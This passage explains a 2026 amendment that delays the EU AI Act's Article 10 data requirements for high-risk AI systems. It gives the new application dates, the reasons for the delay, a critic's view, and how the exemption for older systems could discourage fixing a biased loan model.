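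The 2026 amendment also postponed Article 10, which had been due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. These are the dates now in force:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data for bias checks |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 10, for uses such as hiring, lending and welfare |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 10, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
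| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of these systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought more time.

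The delay could also let more systems avoid Article 10, because high-risk systems already in use when it takes effect are exempt unless their designs change significantly. Only those intended for public authorities have a final deadline to comply. A bank could therefore keep using an older loan model without ever meeting Article 10's requirements, although laws against discrimination would still apply. If regulators count retraining on corrected data as a significant change, the exemption could discourage the bank from fixing the model.
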